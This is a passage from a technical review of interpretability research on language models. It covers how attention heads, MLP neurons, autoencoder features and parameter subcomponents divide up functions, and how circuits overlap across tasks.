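The capacity results can't show whether common things get their own neurons. Garcia and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, any MLP block can be rewritten exactly as a memory of overlapping associations, even one made of separate cells. Basareh and colleagues tested facts with very unequal frequencies and found that capacity grew with width in much the same way, but they measured how many facts fit, not which neurons held them. The entity cells in Qwen2.5 fit this idea, but there is no comparison with rare entities.

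## Splitting heads and weight matrices into finer parts

Most of the evidence so far suggests that heads and neurons each have several functions. They could still consist of smaller parts that have only one, because a model's functions need not match the units its designers chose. Researchers have looked for such parts in the outputs of heads, in the activations of MLP blocks and, most recently, in the weights.

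### Reading every head in GPT-2 small

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer of GPT-2 small. Each autoencoder used the concatenated outputs of the layer's 12 heads, so every feature it learned has a section for each head. Each section is a vector, and its length divided by the sum of all 12 lengths gives that head's share of the feature. If one head's section has length 3, another's has length 1 and the rest are zero, the two heads' shares are 75% and 25%.

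For each of the model's 144 heads, the researchers took the ten features in which the head had the largest share and read the texts that activated them. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. The other 130, about 90%, seemed to have at least two functions. This proportion is much higher than the one Elhelo and Geva found in GPT-2 XL, but they tested only 20 relations, and a dictionary of features can reveal many more functions.

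An autoencoder can learn misleading features, so Kissane and colleagues also checked one head without using one. The features for head 2 in layer 10 had suggested that it does two tasks: copying a digit from earlier in the text, as when "Image 2/8" is followed later by "Image 5/8", and continuing web addresses such as "pic.twitter.com/". They wrote a set of prompts for each task and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 2 hurt performance the most on both sets. The two tasks have little in common, so this head almost certainly has more than one use.

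The 90% figure is less secure. It relies on human interpretation of ten features per head, and it gives a rare function as much weight as a common one. A head that copied digits 99% of the time and completed web addresses the other 1% would still count as having two functions. Kissane and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed some single-function heads, and that ten related features don't prove a head has no other function.

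The same autoencoders showed that two heads with apparently the same job can differ. GPT-2 small has two "induction heads" in layer 5, which continue repeated text. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier, such a head attends to "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. After a single repeated token, head 5.5 gave about 70% of its attention to the token that came next the first time. Head 5.1 gave that token less than 30% after one repeated token but more than 70% after two or more. The researchers then took real examples with longer repeats and changed a token so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 kept an average of 0.43. An experimenter who labels both as induction heads could easily mistake them for redundant.

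Other features respond to syntax. To continue "After John and Mary sat down, John passed the salt to", the model must identify "John" as the repeated name and predict "Mary". Earlier researchers knew that some heads pass on information about where the repeated name first appeared, but not how the heads represent it. Kissane and colleagues found features that depend on whether the name came before or after "and". They tested this by patching the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". Patching from prompts with different names and extra filler text, but the same order around "and", preserved 93% of the difference between the two names' scores, compared with 43% for prompts that only replaced "and" with "alongside".

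### One job spread over several heads

An attention head can do several jobs, and several heads can share one job. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call this combination attention superposition, by analogy with superposition in neurons. To separate the jobs, they trained thousands of very simple heads to replace each attention layer. Each simple head reads from one direction of the residual stream and writes to one direction, so it can move only one number between positions. In the small model Pythia 160M, about 6,000 simple heads replace the 12 original heads of a layer, and only 64 are active on any token.

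About a quarter of the simple heads corresponded to functions spread over several original heads. One of them predicts "you" after a word that "you" has followed before, as in "thank you". Two heads in layer 5 contribute almost equally to this function.

Simple heads often respond to something specific, such as years of birth and death, abbreviations in parentheses, or Apple and its products. But a specific piece of information is sometimes represented by a combination of heads, even though the replacement layer had about 32,000 of them. When Llama 3.1 8B reads "36+62=", three simple heads carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One is active when the number is between 27 and 43, and another when its last digit is 4, 5 or 6. The third is active when the last digit is 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 meets all three conditions.

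The simple heads aren't fully separate, though. In Pythia, each group of 64 shares one set of query and key matrices, because giving each head its own made the replacement too large and shrinking the matrices made it less accurate. Heads in the same group therefore read from the same positions, whatever they copy. Most of the simple heads also stayed inactive after training. The number of functions that He and colleagues found in a layer thus depends partly on how they designed the replacement, and dividing 6,000 by 12 doesn't give the number of functions a real head has.

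### Features and neurons for facts

The same approach might separate facts that share neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared neurons with autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In each layer, they used existing autoencoders for the residual stream after the attention block, the MLP neuron activations, and the residual stream after the MLP block. For each fact, they kept the most active features and compared them with knowledge neurons found by an attribution method. They then set the selected units to zero and measured the proportional drop in the probability of the right answer.

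Removing the features from the residual stream after the MLP block reduced the probability by about 85% on average, almost twice as much as removing the neurons. Removing just one of these features reduced it by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing a single neuron. The features were also easier to describe. When GPT-4o mini predicted activations from a description, its predictions correlated with the real values at about 0.6 for features, four times as high as for neurons.

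The comparison favours features in several ways. A residual-stream feature can carry anything earlier layers have written there, including the finished answer, so removing it may do a lot of damage even if it has nothing to do with storage. Features of the MLP activations allow a fairer comparison, and removing them still cut the probability by about three quarters. But each of these features is a pattern across many of the layer's 9,216 neurons, so removing one changes many neurons at once. Removing a feature also meant replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors may have added to the damage. Arora and colleagues compared neurons and features more evenly and found circuits of neurons as small as circuits of features, but they did not compare how well each separates individual facts.

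Chen and colleagues also tested how specific the units were. They chose five relations, such as a person's employer, and identified the features and neurons for facts with those relations. They then ran the model on 2,591 facts at a time and raised the proportion with the chosen relations from 0% to 100%. The features were nearly inactive at 0% and became steadily more active as the proportion rose. The neurons were already active at 0% and changed little. This is good evidence that the features are more specific than the neurons to the five relations as a group. The experiment does not show whether any feature belongs to a single fact. The researchers chose not to test facts one at a time because so few features are active on any one fact that they could look separate by chance.

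Finally, they tried to erase facts. They trained the models on 1,500 invented private details, such as social security numbers, and then removed weights linked to the neurons or features for each detail. The table gives approximate results.

| Result after erasure | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Model fails on the original question | 80% | 65% |
| Model fails on a reworded question | 70% | 25% |
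| Model still answers unrelated questions | 70% | 20% |

The neuron method lost most of the unrelated answers, as expected if neurons serve many facts. But it set a neuron's entire value vector to zero, while the feature method removed only selected entries, so some of the feature method's advantage may come from making smaller cuts rather than from choosing better units.

Features can have several uses too. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) selected the 80 most active units in Gemma 2 2B for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of the selected coordinates of the residual stream were common to all four, compared with 18% of the selected features in an autoencoder with about 16,000 features and a smaller share in one with about 65,000. Autoencoders evidently reduce sharing without removing it, though some of the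 remaining overlap may come from features that are active on nearly all text.

### Taking the weights apart

Autoencoders describe activations, which are the results of a model's calculations. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and their collaborators have instead tried to split up the weights used in those calculations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied their method to a model with 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons. They split its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that handle the vocabulary, into pieces called subcomponents.

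A subcomponent is a matrix of rank one, which means that two vectors define it completely:

W ≈ sum over c of u_c v_cᵀ

The subcomponent takes the dot product of v with its input and outputs u multiplied by the result. It resembles an MLP neuron without the nonlinear function, but it belongs to a single weight matrix, and its vectors need not align with individual neurons. In an attention layer, it can also span all the heads. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate functions in superposition.

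There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum. Training looks for one that meets four conditions:

1. The subcomponents add up to the original weights.
2. The model needs as few of them as possible on any input.
3. Removing any combination of the others, completely or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged.
4. Few subcomponents are needed very often, which discourages a single one from combining unrelated functions.

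A second neural network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If this importance is g, then during training the subcomponent operates at a strength of:

strength = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r can be any value from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always runs at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can run at any strength. Some values of r are random. An optimiser chooses others to change the model's output as much as possible, which is why the researchers call this adversarial ablation.

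The third condition is much stricter than it may sound. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score of "her" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so an experimenter who removed them together would conclude that neither is necessary. But removing only the second raises the odds of "her" by a factor of about 20. An adversary choosing which subcomponents to remove would find this case, so the method has to count both as necessary.

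Without this condition, one could invent a separate subcomponent for every training text and give it whatever weights reproduce the model's output on that text. Each subcomponent would look perfectly specific, but together they would form a lookup table unrelated to how the model works.

The method used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token. With just the necessary ones in place, the model predicts text only about as well as the original did after 12% of its training.

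### Looking back to the last boundary

In most of the attention studies so far, researchers asked which head does a job. Bushnaq and colleagues found no query or key subcomponent in layer 1, the second of the four layers, that belongs to just one head. Since the query and key matrices are sums of subcomponents, the score that a head gives an earlier token is a sum over pairs:

score(i, j) = sum over pairs of a_query(i) × s(i − j) × a_key(j)

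The two a terms are the activations of a query subcomponent at the current token i and a key subcomponent at the earlier token j. The factor s is the strength of the pair in that head at the distance between i and j.

Query subcomponent 316 is necessary on 96.7% of tokens and pairs with key subcomponent 329, which is necessary on 99.8%. Their interaction is strongest at short distances, so they direct attention to the last few tokens. Head L1H1, in layer 1, gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and other researchers would call it a "previous token head". But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed query subcomponent 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had paid much attention to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

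The same query also pairs with key subcomponent 119, which is necessary on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation marks, brackets and line breaks, along with some common words such as "the" and "and". This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, usually ones further back. Bushnaq and colleagues call this behaviour "previous syntax boundary movement".

An example with invented numbers shows how one query can serve both purposes. Suppose query 316 has an activation of 2 at the current word. Key 329 has an activation of 1 on every token, and key 119 has an activation of 3 on a comma and 0 on ordinary words. In one head, the pair of query 316 and key 329 has a strength of 1.5 at a distance of one token and 0 at four tokens. The pair of query 316 and key 119 has a strength of 0 at one token and 0.5 at four. The previous word then scores 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3, and a comma four tokens back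 scores 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3, so the head attends equally to both. An ordinary word in the comma's place would score 0.

The strengths differ between heads, so the six heads in layer 1 of this model share boundary tracking by attending to boundaries at different distances. L1H4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, and L1H0 and L1H5 to ones a few tokens back. L1H2 attends weakly to very recent ones, and L1H3 seems to respond to a smaller set of boundary tokens. L1H1 has the clearest function of the six, which is attending to the previous token, but it also helps track boundaries, mostly by attending more to the current token when that token is a boundary.

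The evidence is stronger for the previous-token pair than for the boundary pair, because Bushnaq and colleagues tested the first with an ablation but calculated the second from weights and activations. Query 316 may also combine several functions. It is active on almost every token, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledged that the method would have trouble separating circuits that are all active on every token.

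### Detecting "it is" and "there is"

Query subcomponent 308 in the same layer is active much less often. It responds to verbs that link a subject to a description, such as "is", "seems" and "remain". Removing it usually makes a difference only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", and not in phrases such as "he was" or "they are". A query can affect attention only if there is a matching key, so the subcomponent can be strongly active and still have no effect.

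Two keys match this query. Key 218 responds to "it", and key 485 responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The query's pair with key 218 therefore detects "it is", while its pair with key 485 detects "there is" and, less reliably, "it is". In "make it probable", for example, only the pair with key 218 picks out "it". Both pairs work mainly through head L1H3, with a smaller contribution from L1H5. They also tend to pass on information through the same four value subcomponents, though at least one other is associated only with key 485.

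These are among the most specific grammatical units in the decomposition, but they are crude. The "it is" pair doesn't distinguish a pronoun that refers to something, as in "It is mine", from one that refers to nothing, as in "It is raining". It sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't investigate how later layers use this information. Because the two detectors overlap, the model could probably still recognise many cases of "it is" without one of them.

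### The princess who lost her crown

Bushnaq and colleagues next followed a pronoun from the first layer to the output. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would keep this prediction when they removed everything else, and found just six:

- **At "princess":** two subcomponents in the first MLP block respond to the word and write information that it refers to a woman.
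- **From "princess" to "lost":** two subcomponents in the last attention layer copy that information forward. Removing the second of these from the full model changes its top prediction from "her" to "his".
- **At "lost":** two subcomponents in the third MLP block respond to the verb and raise the scores of pronouns that could follow it.

With only these six subcomponents in place, the probability of "her" is 0.895, and the same six also produce "her" after "The lady lost". But the explanation seems incomplete, because the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could choose how strongly to run all the other subcomponents.

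The researchers then repeated the search with the adversary present and got a circuit of 150 subcomponents. They did the same for "The prince lost", where the unmodified model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The table shows the probability of the right pronoun in each test.

| Circuit | Everything else removed | Random strengths for the rest | Adversarial strengths for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
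| Princess, 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Princess, 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Prince, 160 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

Random strengths don't expose the problem, since the small circuit does even better in the second column than when it runs alone. A circuit of 14 subcomponents that the researchers found using random strengths also fell below 0.0005 against the adversary.

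The small circuit's score of 0.895 is suspiciously high, since the full model reaches only 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents raise the score of "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that would predict other words, and removing those parts removes the competition. The circuit also contains no query or key subcomponents, so every attention score is zero and a head reads equally from all the available words. That works in an opening of three words, but in a long text "princess" would get only a tiny fraction of the attention. The full model directs attention to "princess" with a query and a key that are active on almost every token, as part of a general mechanism for reading from the previous word.

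The large circuits for the two prompts share 95 subcomponents at the same positions, including those that respond to the verb. The subcomponents that carry gender information differ, and the difference is asymmetric. Those that respond to "prince" in the small circuit are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents from the prince circuit, the model predicted "his". The model seems to predict "his" by default and "her" only when specific information is present, much as pythia-1b defaults to singular verbs.

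### Closing an angled bracket

A second example shows how the boundary pair might be useful. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547, so it must have kept track of the bracket that opened four tokens earlier. The adversarial search found a circuit of 158 subcomponents. In layer 1, query 316 at "v" attends to earlier tokens through both of its partners, the previous-token key and the boundary key. Both keys are necessary at the opening bracket.

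Some of the information that the attention layers copy from the opening bracket is specific to its type. In layer 1, three of the eight value subcomponents there respond mainly to angled brackets, while most of the others respond to wider groups of punctuation and delimiters. Layer 2 seems to carry much of the information about which kind of bracket is open. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed that layer's attention outputs at "v", the model still predicted a closing bracket, but probability shifted away from the correct kind. The probability of ">" fell to 0.02, while the probability of a closing parenthesis rose from 0.079 to 0.279.

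Two MLP subcomponents later in the model have the largest direct effect on ">". Removing one cut the probability of ">" to 0.158, removing the other cut it to 0.243, and removing both cut it to 0.046. Again, the model mostly switched to other closing symbols. These two subcomponents have nearly a single purpose, at least in this example, but they depend on attention subcomponents that the model uses on almost any text.

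### Small circuits under a harder test

The bracket example also provides a check on the adversarial test, which agreed with an ordinary ablation of the full model when the usual circuit test did not. Removing the attention outputs of layer 1 at "v" from the full model cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model needs them. In the usual test, the researchers removed the same outputs from their circuit and switched off everything outside it. The probability stayed at about 1.000, which would suggest that these outputs do nothing. When the researchers instead used adversarial strengths for everything outside the circuit, the probability fell to 0.021.

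Bushnaq and colleagues believe the problem affects much of the research on circuits, since most studies test a circuit by switching off everything else at once. This checks only one of the many possible combinations of active and inactive parts. The princess prompt also works normally in the intact model, where every part is active. But the small circuit fails at combinations in between, when some of the parts that favour other words are active and the parts that normally balance them are not. A small circuit can therefore be enough to produce an answer while leaving out most of the units that take part in producing it.

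This affects the agreement circuits in larger models to different degrees. Arora and colleagues tested their 200 neurons by holding all the others at their average activations, so an adversary might well find that many more neurons matter. Yao and colleagues' circuit of 18 neurons and one head also worked when the other neurons had activations from sentences with the opposite number. This is a harder test because those activations carry contrary information, but it is still far from the worst case. Nobody has tried adversarial ablation on either circuit.

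An adversary can also be too strict. In a network that uses superposition, every inactive function adds a little noise, and this noise normally cancels out. An adversary could remove only the functions whose noise is negative, which would leave a large error even if the circuit were correct. Bushnaq and colleagues partly prevent this when they evaluate the whole decomposition by making the adversary use the same strengths for many texts. They acknowledge that they don't know how much robustness to demand.

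Their own decomposition is only moderately robust. They measure the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. It was 0.83 after the adversary had 20 steps to improve its choices, and it rose to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. The circuit's count of 150 subcomponents is also provisional. The circuit kept a probability of 0.443 against an adversary with only four steps, and its size depends on how heavily the search penalises each additional subcomponent. The princess and prince searches used different penalties, so the difference between 150 and 160 means little.

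### Features that split and pieces that merge

The researcher chooses how many features a learned dictionary has, and this choice can make features look more specific than anything in the model. As an autoencoder or similar tool gets larger, a feature for punctuation might split into one for commas in lists, one for commas in dates and so on. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a large enough dictionary could have a separate feature for every text in the training data. It could also have one for every fact, even if the model stored all its facts in shared neurons. A feature that responds only to the capital of Ireland would therefore be weak evidence for a fact cell.

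Parameter subcomponents don't seem to split in this way. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the dictionaries they trained for comparison, which imitate MLP blocks, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. This suggests that the count of subcomponents reflects something about the model, though the evidence so far comes only from small models. The 67-million-parameter model has less than 1% of the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B and may be unable to recall many of the facts that larger models can.

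Some subcomponents appear to have one narrow use. Six in the third MLP block respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output of one of them, and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They admit they picked this example because it looked easy. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

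Other subcomponents still combine unrelated functions, despite the penalty meant to prevent this. Some seem to take part in two different calculations, depending on whether their activation is positive or negative, as gated neurons can. One of the six subcomponents in the small princess circuit responds to women's names and text about women, but also to various other contexts, many of which seem to be scientific.

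## Comparing the units used in different tasks

Testing a unit on one task doesn't show what else it does. Most comparisons so far have been within one area, such as between different types of agreement or different factual relations, and have found some shared units. Other studies have compared tasks as different as choosing a verb, adding numbers and working out how someone feels.

### Measuring overlap

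The simplest measure ranks the units for each task, usually by attribution score, and counts how many are near the top of both lists. This count depends on the length of the lists, so researchers often report the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union:

J(A, B) = (number of units in both A and B) / (number of units in A, B or both)

Suppose a model has a million neurons, and an experimenter takes the top 1,000 for subject-verb agreement and the top 1,000 for pronoun gender. If the lists share 200 neurons, they contain 1,800 different neurons in total, and the index is 200 / 1,800, or 0.11. Two random lists would typically share one neuron, for an index of 0.0005, so an index that looks low can be far above chance.

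Differences in size also lower the index. If a circuit of 1,000 units contains every unit of a circuit of 100, the index is only 0.1.

Neither counting method measures how much each unit matters. One way to measure this is to ablate the units for task A and see how much performance on task B drops. Another, called cross-task faithfulness, is to test whether A's circuit can perform task B when every unit outside the circuit is given its activation from an altered prompt that calls for a different answer. It uses the same formula as ordinary faithfulness, except that the baseline is the model's score on the altered prompt instead of its score with every unit set to its average activation. The two tests can give different results. If task B needs all of A's units and many others, ablating A's circuit would ruin performance on B, but the circuit couldn't perform B alone.

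### The same heads for names and colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The first is the name task that Kissane and colleagues also used. For example, after a text about Matthew and Robert, the model should continue "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". In the second task, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one.

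Path patching showed that the model handles both tasks in three stages:

1. Early heads detect a repeated word, such as the second "Robert" or the second "pencil".
2. Middle heads use this information to guide later ones. For names, "inhibition heads" steer them away from Robert. For colours, "content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about.
3. "Mover heads" attend to one of the possible answers and copy it to the output.

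Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. The two circuits shared 25 heads. Another four were only in the name circuit and three were only in the colour circuit, so the Jaccard index is 25/32, or 78%.

The researchers also tested whether the shared parts work the same way in both tasks. GPT-2 Medium always answered the colour question with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but attended to right and wrong colours alike. The researchers made three of these heads split their attention between the two wrong colours, and did the same with a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Together, these changes raised accuracy to 93.7% and caused no new mistakes.

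Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the intervention used information about which colours were wrong. The negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1% by lowering the scores of those colours. The inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%, and their result is more informative because the mover heads responded by attending less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. The connection between the two groups of heads therefore works for colours as well as names, although the model doesn't use it well for colours without the intervention.

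Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because it seemed to need a similar strategy to the name task, so the 78% overlap is probably unusually high. The circuit for choosing a later year had 18 components, including MLP blocks, and only three of them were in the name circuit. The circuit for capital cities shared four of its 16 components with both the name and colour circuits, and all four were mover heads. These heads help the model answer "Paris" when asked about France, but they also copy names and colours from a prompt, so they are poor candidates for the place where the model stores the fact.

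The overlap shrank in larger versions of GPT-2. Of the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But several of the name task's heads in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover heads on the colour task, though they weren't among that task's top ten. A larger model can have many heads that do the same job and use different ones for different tasks, so a low overlap doesn't show that the heads have different functions.

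### Separate groups of neurons for grammar and reasoning

The largest comparison so far, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), found much clearer divisions. It tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain.

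Each task consisted of minimal pairs, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Han and colleagues calculated attribution scores for every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt and kept the top 0.1% for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons. The average Jaccard index was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, which means that two tasks had roughly 23% of their neurons in common within a domain and 6% across domains.

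The researchers then tested the model on one task while setting the top neurons for another task to the activations they would have on the altered version of the prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were from the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
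|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Language neurons were the most selective. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker, because the difference between its last two columns wasn't statistically significant. Formal reasoning strongly influences the overall averages because it accounts for about two thirds of the pairs within a domain. Nine of its 20 tasks are arithmetic, and some differ only in whether the prompt uses digits or words.

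The large losses of accuracy are partly due to the method, which gives the neurons information that points to the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues used average activations in Qwen2.5 32B instead, the loss fell from 19.6 points to 6.2 within the language domain and from 14.9 to 1.8 within physical reasoning. Losses in other domains were smaller still, so the division between domains remained, but accuracy depends less on these neurons than the main results suggest.

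### Could shared vocabulary explain the groups?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so they might share neurons that respond to vocabulary. To test this, Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four groups by how many neurons they shared and compared these groups with the four domains. The agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is expected by chance. Sorting the tasks by the similarity of their prompts gave at most 0.39, which came from measuring similarity with a model trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. Han and colleagues also found that tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict.

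The second check used GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but fails almost all the others. The language tasks used different neurons from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning hardly differed from one another. If vocabulary alone produced the groups, they should have appeared in GPT-2 small too. However, the top 0.1% of its MLP neurons is only about 37 neurons, which makes the overlaps noisy.

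Both checks concern only the prompts. The answers to addition, multiplication and many of the coding tasks are numbers, while the answers to the emotion tasks are feelings. A neuron that raises the score of "7" relative to "3" could help with all the numerical tasks without taking part in any calculation. Measuring only at the last token before the answer makes such neurons especially likely to appear on the lists.

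Even if the groups are real, the neurons in them could still have several functions. Suppose 60 neurons serve three grammatical tasks and another 60 serve three arithmetic tasks, with each task using a random half of its group. Two tasks in the same group then share about 15 neurons, a Jaccard index of 0.33, and tasks in different groups share none. About half of the neurons serve at least two tasks, even though the groups are completely separate. Han and colleagues' results are evidence against neurons that help with every task, but not evidence for neurons specialized for facts. None of their 46 tasks tests recall of a fact like the capital of a country.

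### A different result for grammar

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, found much less sharing between grammatical tasks. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they compared five "formal" tasks, including subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns and plurals of invented words, with five "functional" ones, including tracking objects in boxes and recalling capitals. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit of connections between heads and MLP blocks that preserved at least 85% of performance.

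The median Jaccard index between circuits was 0.15 for two formal (grammar) tasks, 0.11 for two functional tasks and 0.11 for one of each. Random circuits with a realistic structure mostly scored below 0.02, so all of these overlaps are well above chance, but pairs of grammar tasks overlap only slightly more than other pairs. Even very similar tasks can score far below the maximum of 1. The circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming the country that a capital belongs to had an index of only 0.43.

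Cross-task faithfulness separated formal from functional tasks somewhat more clearly. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 when a circuit from one category performed a task from the other. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own group. The researchers suggest that models have a loose collection of grammatical mechanisms, and that different combinations can perform the same task. This would fit the backup heads and self-repair seen in ablation experiments.

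In both studies, grammatical tasks have more in common with one another than with reasoning, at least in what their units can do. The results differ on whether grammatical tasks use the same units. The language tasks in Han and colleagues' study overlapped about ten times as much with one another as with other domains, while the formal circuits in Hanna and colleagues' study overlapped only about 1.4 times as much with one another as with functional ones.

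### Units, thresholds and model size

The choice of unit probably explains much of the disagreement. Every MLP block was part of every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found, but a block contains thousands of neurons, so different tasks could use different neurons in the same block. They repeated the analysis with what they call neurons, but these are output coordinates of heads and MLP blocks, so this analysis doesn't separate the neurons inside a block either.

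*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) directly compared circuits made of heads and whole MLP blocks with circuits made of MLP neurons, using six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 across tasks, and removing a task's own circuit of this kind reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's. Circuits of MLP neurons overlapped only when the tasks were closely related, and removing them mostly reduced performance on the task they came from. These models are smaller than any of the six that Han and colleagues tested, so neurons can be specific to a task even when the model is not very large.

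The threshold matters too. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with longer and shorter lists of neurons. The last column of the table gives the index for two random lists of the same length.

| Neurons kept | Same domain | Different domains | Ratio | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
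| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

The highest-ranked neurons are the most specific to a domain. By the top 5%, the ratio drops to 1.4, about the same as for Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks. Their circuits of output coordinates were even larger, at 12% to 40% of the model, so they would have included many units with small and general effects. Even in the top 0.1%, though, the lists for tasks from different domains overlap about 60 times as much as random lists would.

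The role of model size is harder to judge, because the smallest model in one study is three times the size of the largest in the other. Among Han and colleagues' six models, the ratio showed no clear trend with size. It was 3.5 in the 24-billion-parameter model, 5.9 in one of the two 32-billion-parameter models, and 4.3 in the largest.

The choice of tasks may also contribute. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, compared with two of Hanna and colleagues' five formal tasks. A few neurons for grammatical number could therefore account for much of the overlap that Han and colleagues found.

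Li and Subramani's results also suggest caution in interpreting a task's list of neurons. They found a circuit for each example, then kept the neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples. These made up only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit, compared with about 80% to 90% for heads and MLP blocks. Most of the neurons that matter for one sum may therefore not matter for the next. The results also depend heavily on the attribution method. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits of heads and MLP blocks with an average Jaccard index of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 that one of those methods gave for different tasks.

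### Heads that switch between facts

An attention head can be part of the circuits for two tasks and do different things in each. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested this by keeping the facts in a prompt the same and changing only the question. Each prompt stated whether three links between invented names were present or absent. For example, Fact 1 might be that a link from Perepoda to Botageto is present. The prompt then asked whether the link in one of the facts, either Fact 1 or Fact 2, was present.

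The researchers switched the task by editing the model's activations, without changing the written question. They averaged the residual stream before layer 12 over prompts that asked about Fact 2 and subtracted the average over prompts that asked about Fact 1. They computed this difference only from prompts where both facts had the same answer, so that it would reflect which fact was asked about and not the answer. Adding the difference to the residual stream on a prompt about Fact 1 made Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B answer about Fact 2. Subtracting it had the reverse effect. The edit changed the answer on all 512 test prompts where the two facts had different answers, and on none of the 512 where they had the same answer. Random edits of the same size never changed it.

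To measure how strongly a head responds to a fact, the researchers changed the fact from absent to present and calculated the squared change in the head's output. The table shows the averages for two heads in each model when the written question is about Fact 1.

| Head | Fact 1, before edit | Fact 1, after edit | Fact 2, before edit | Fact 2, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, L26H9 | 81.6 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 83.5 |
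| Gemma, L32H7 | 16.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 16.7 |
| Qwen, L24H17 | 23.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen, L32H13 | 63.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 66.3 |

The four heads in the table switched almost completely from one fact to the other. Most other heads in the later layers shifted in the same direction, so the change isn't specific to those four.

### Predicting one head from another

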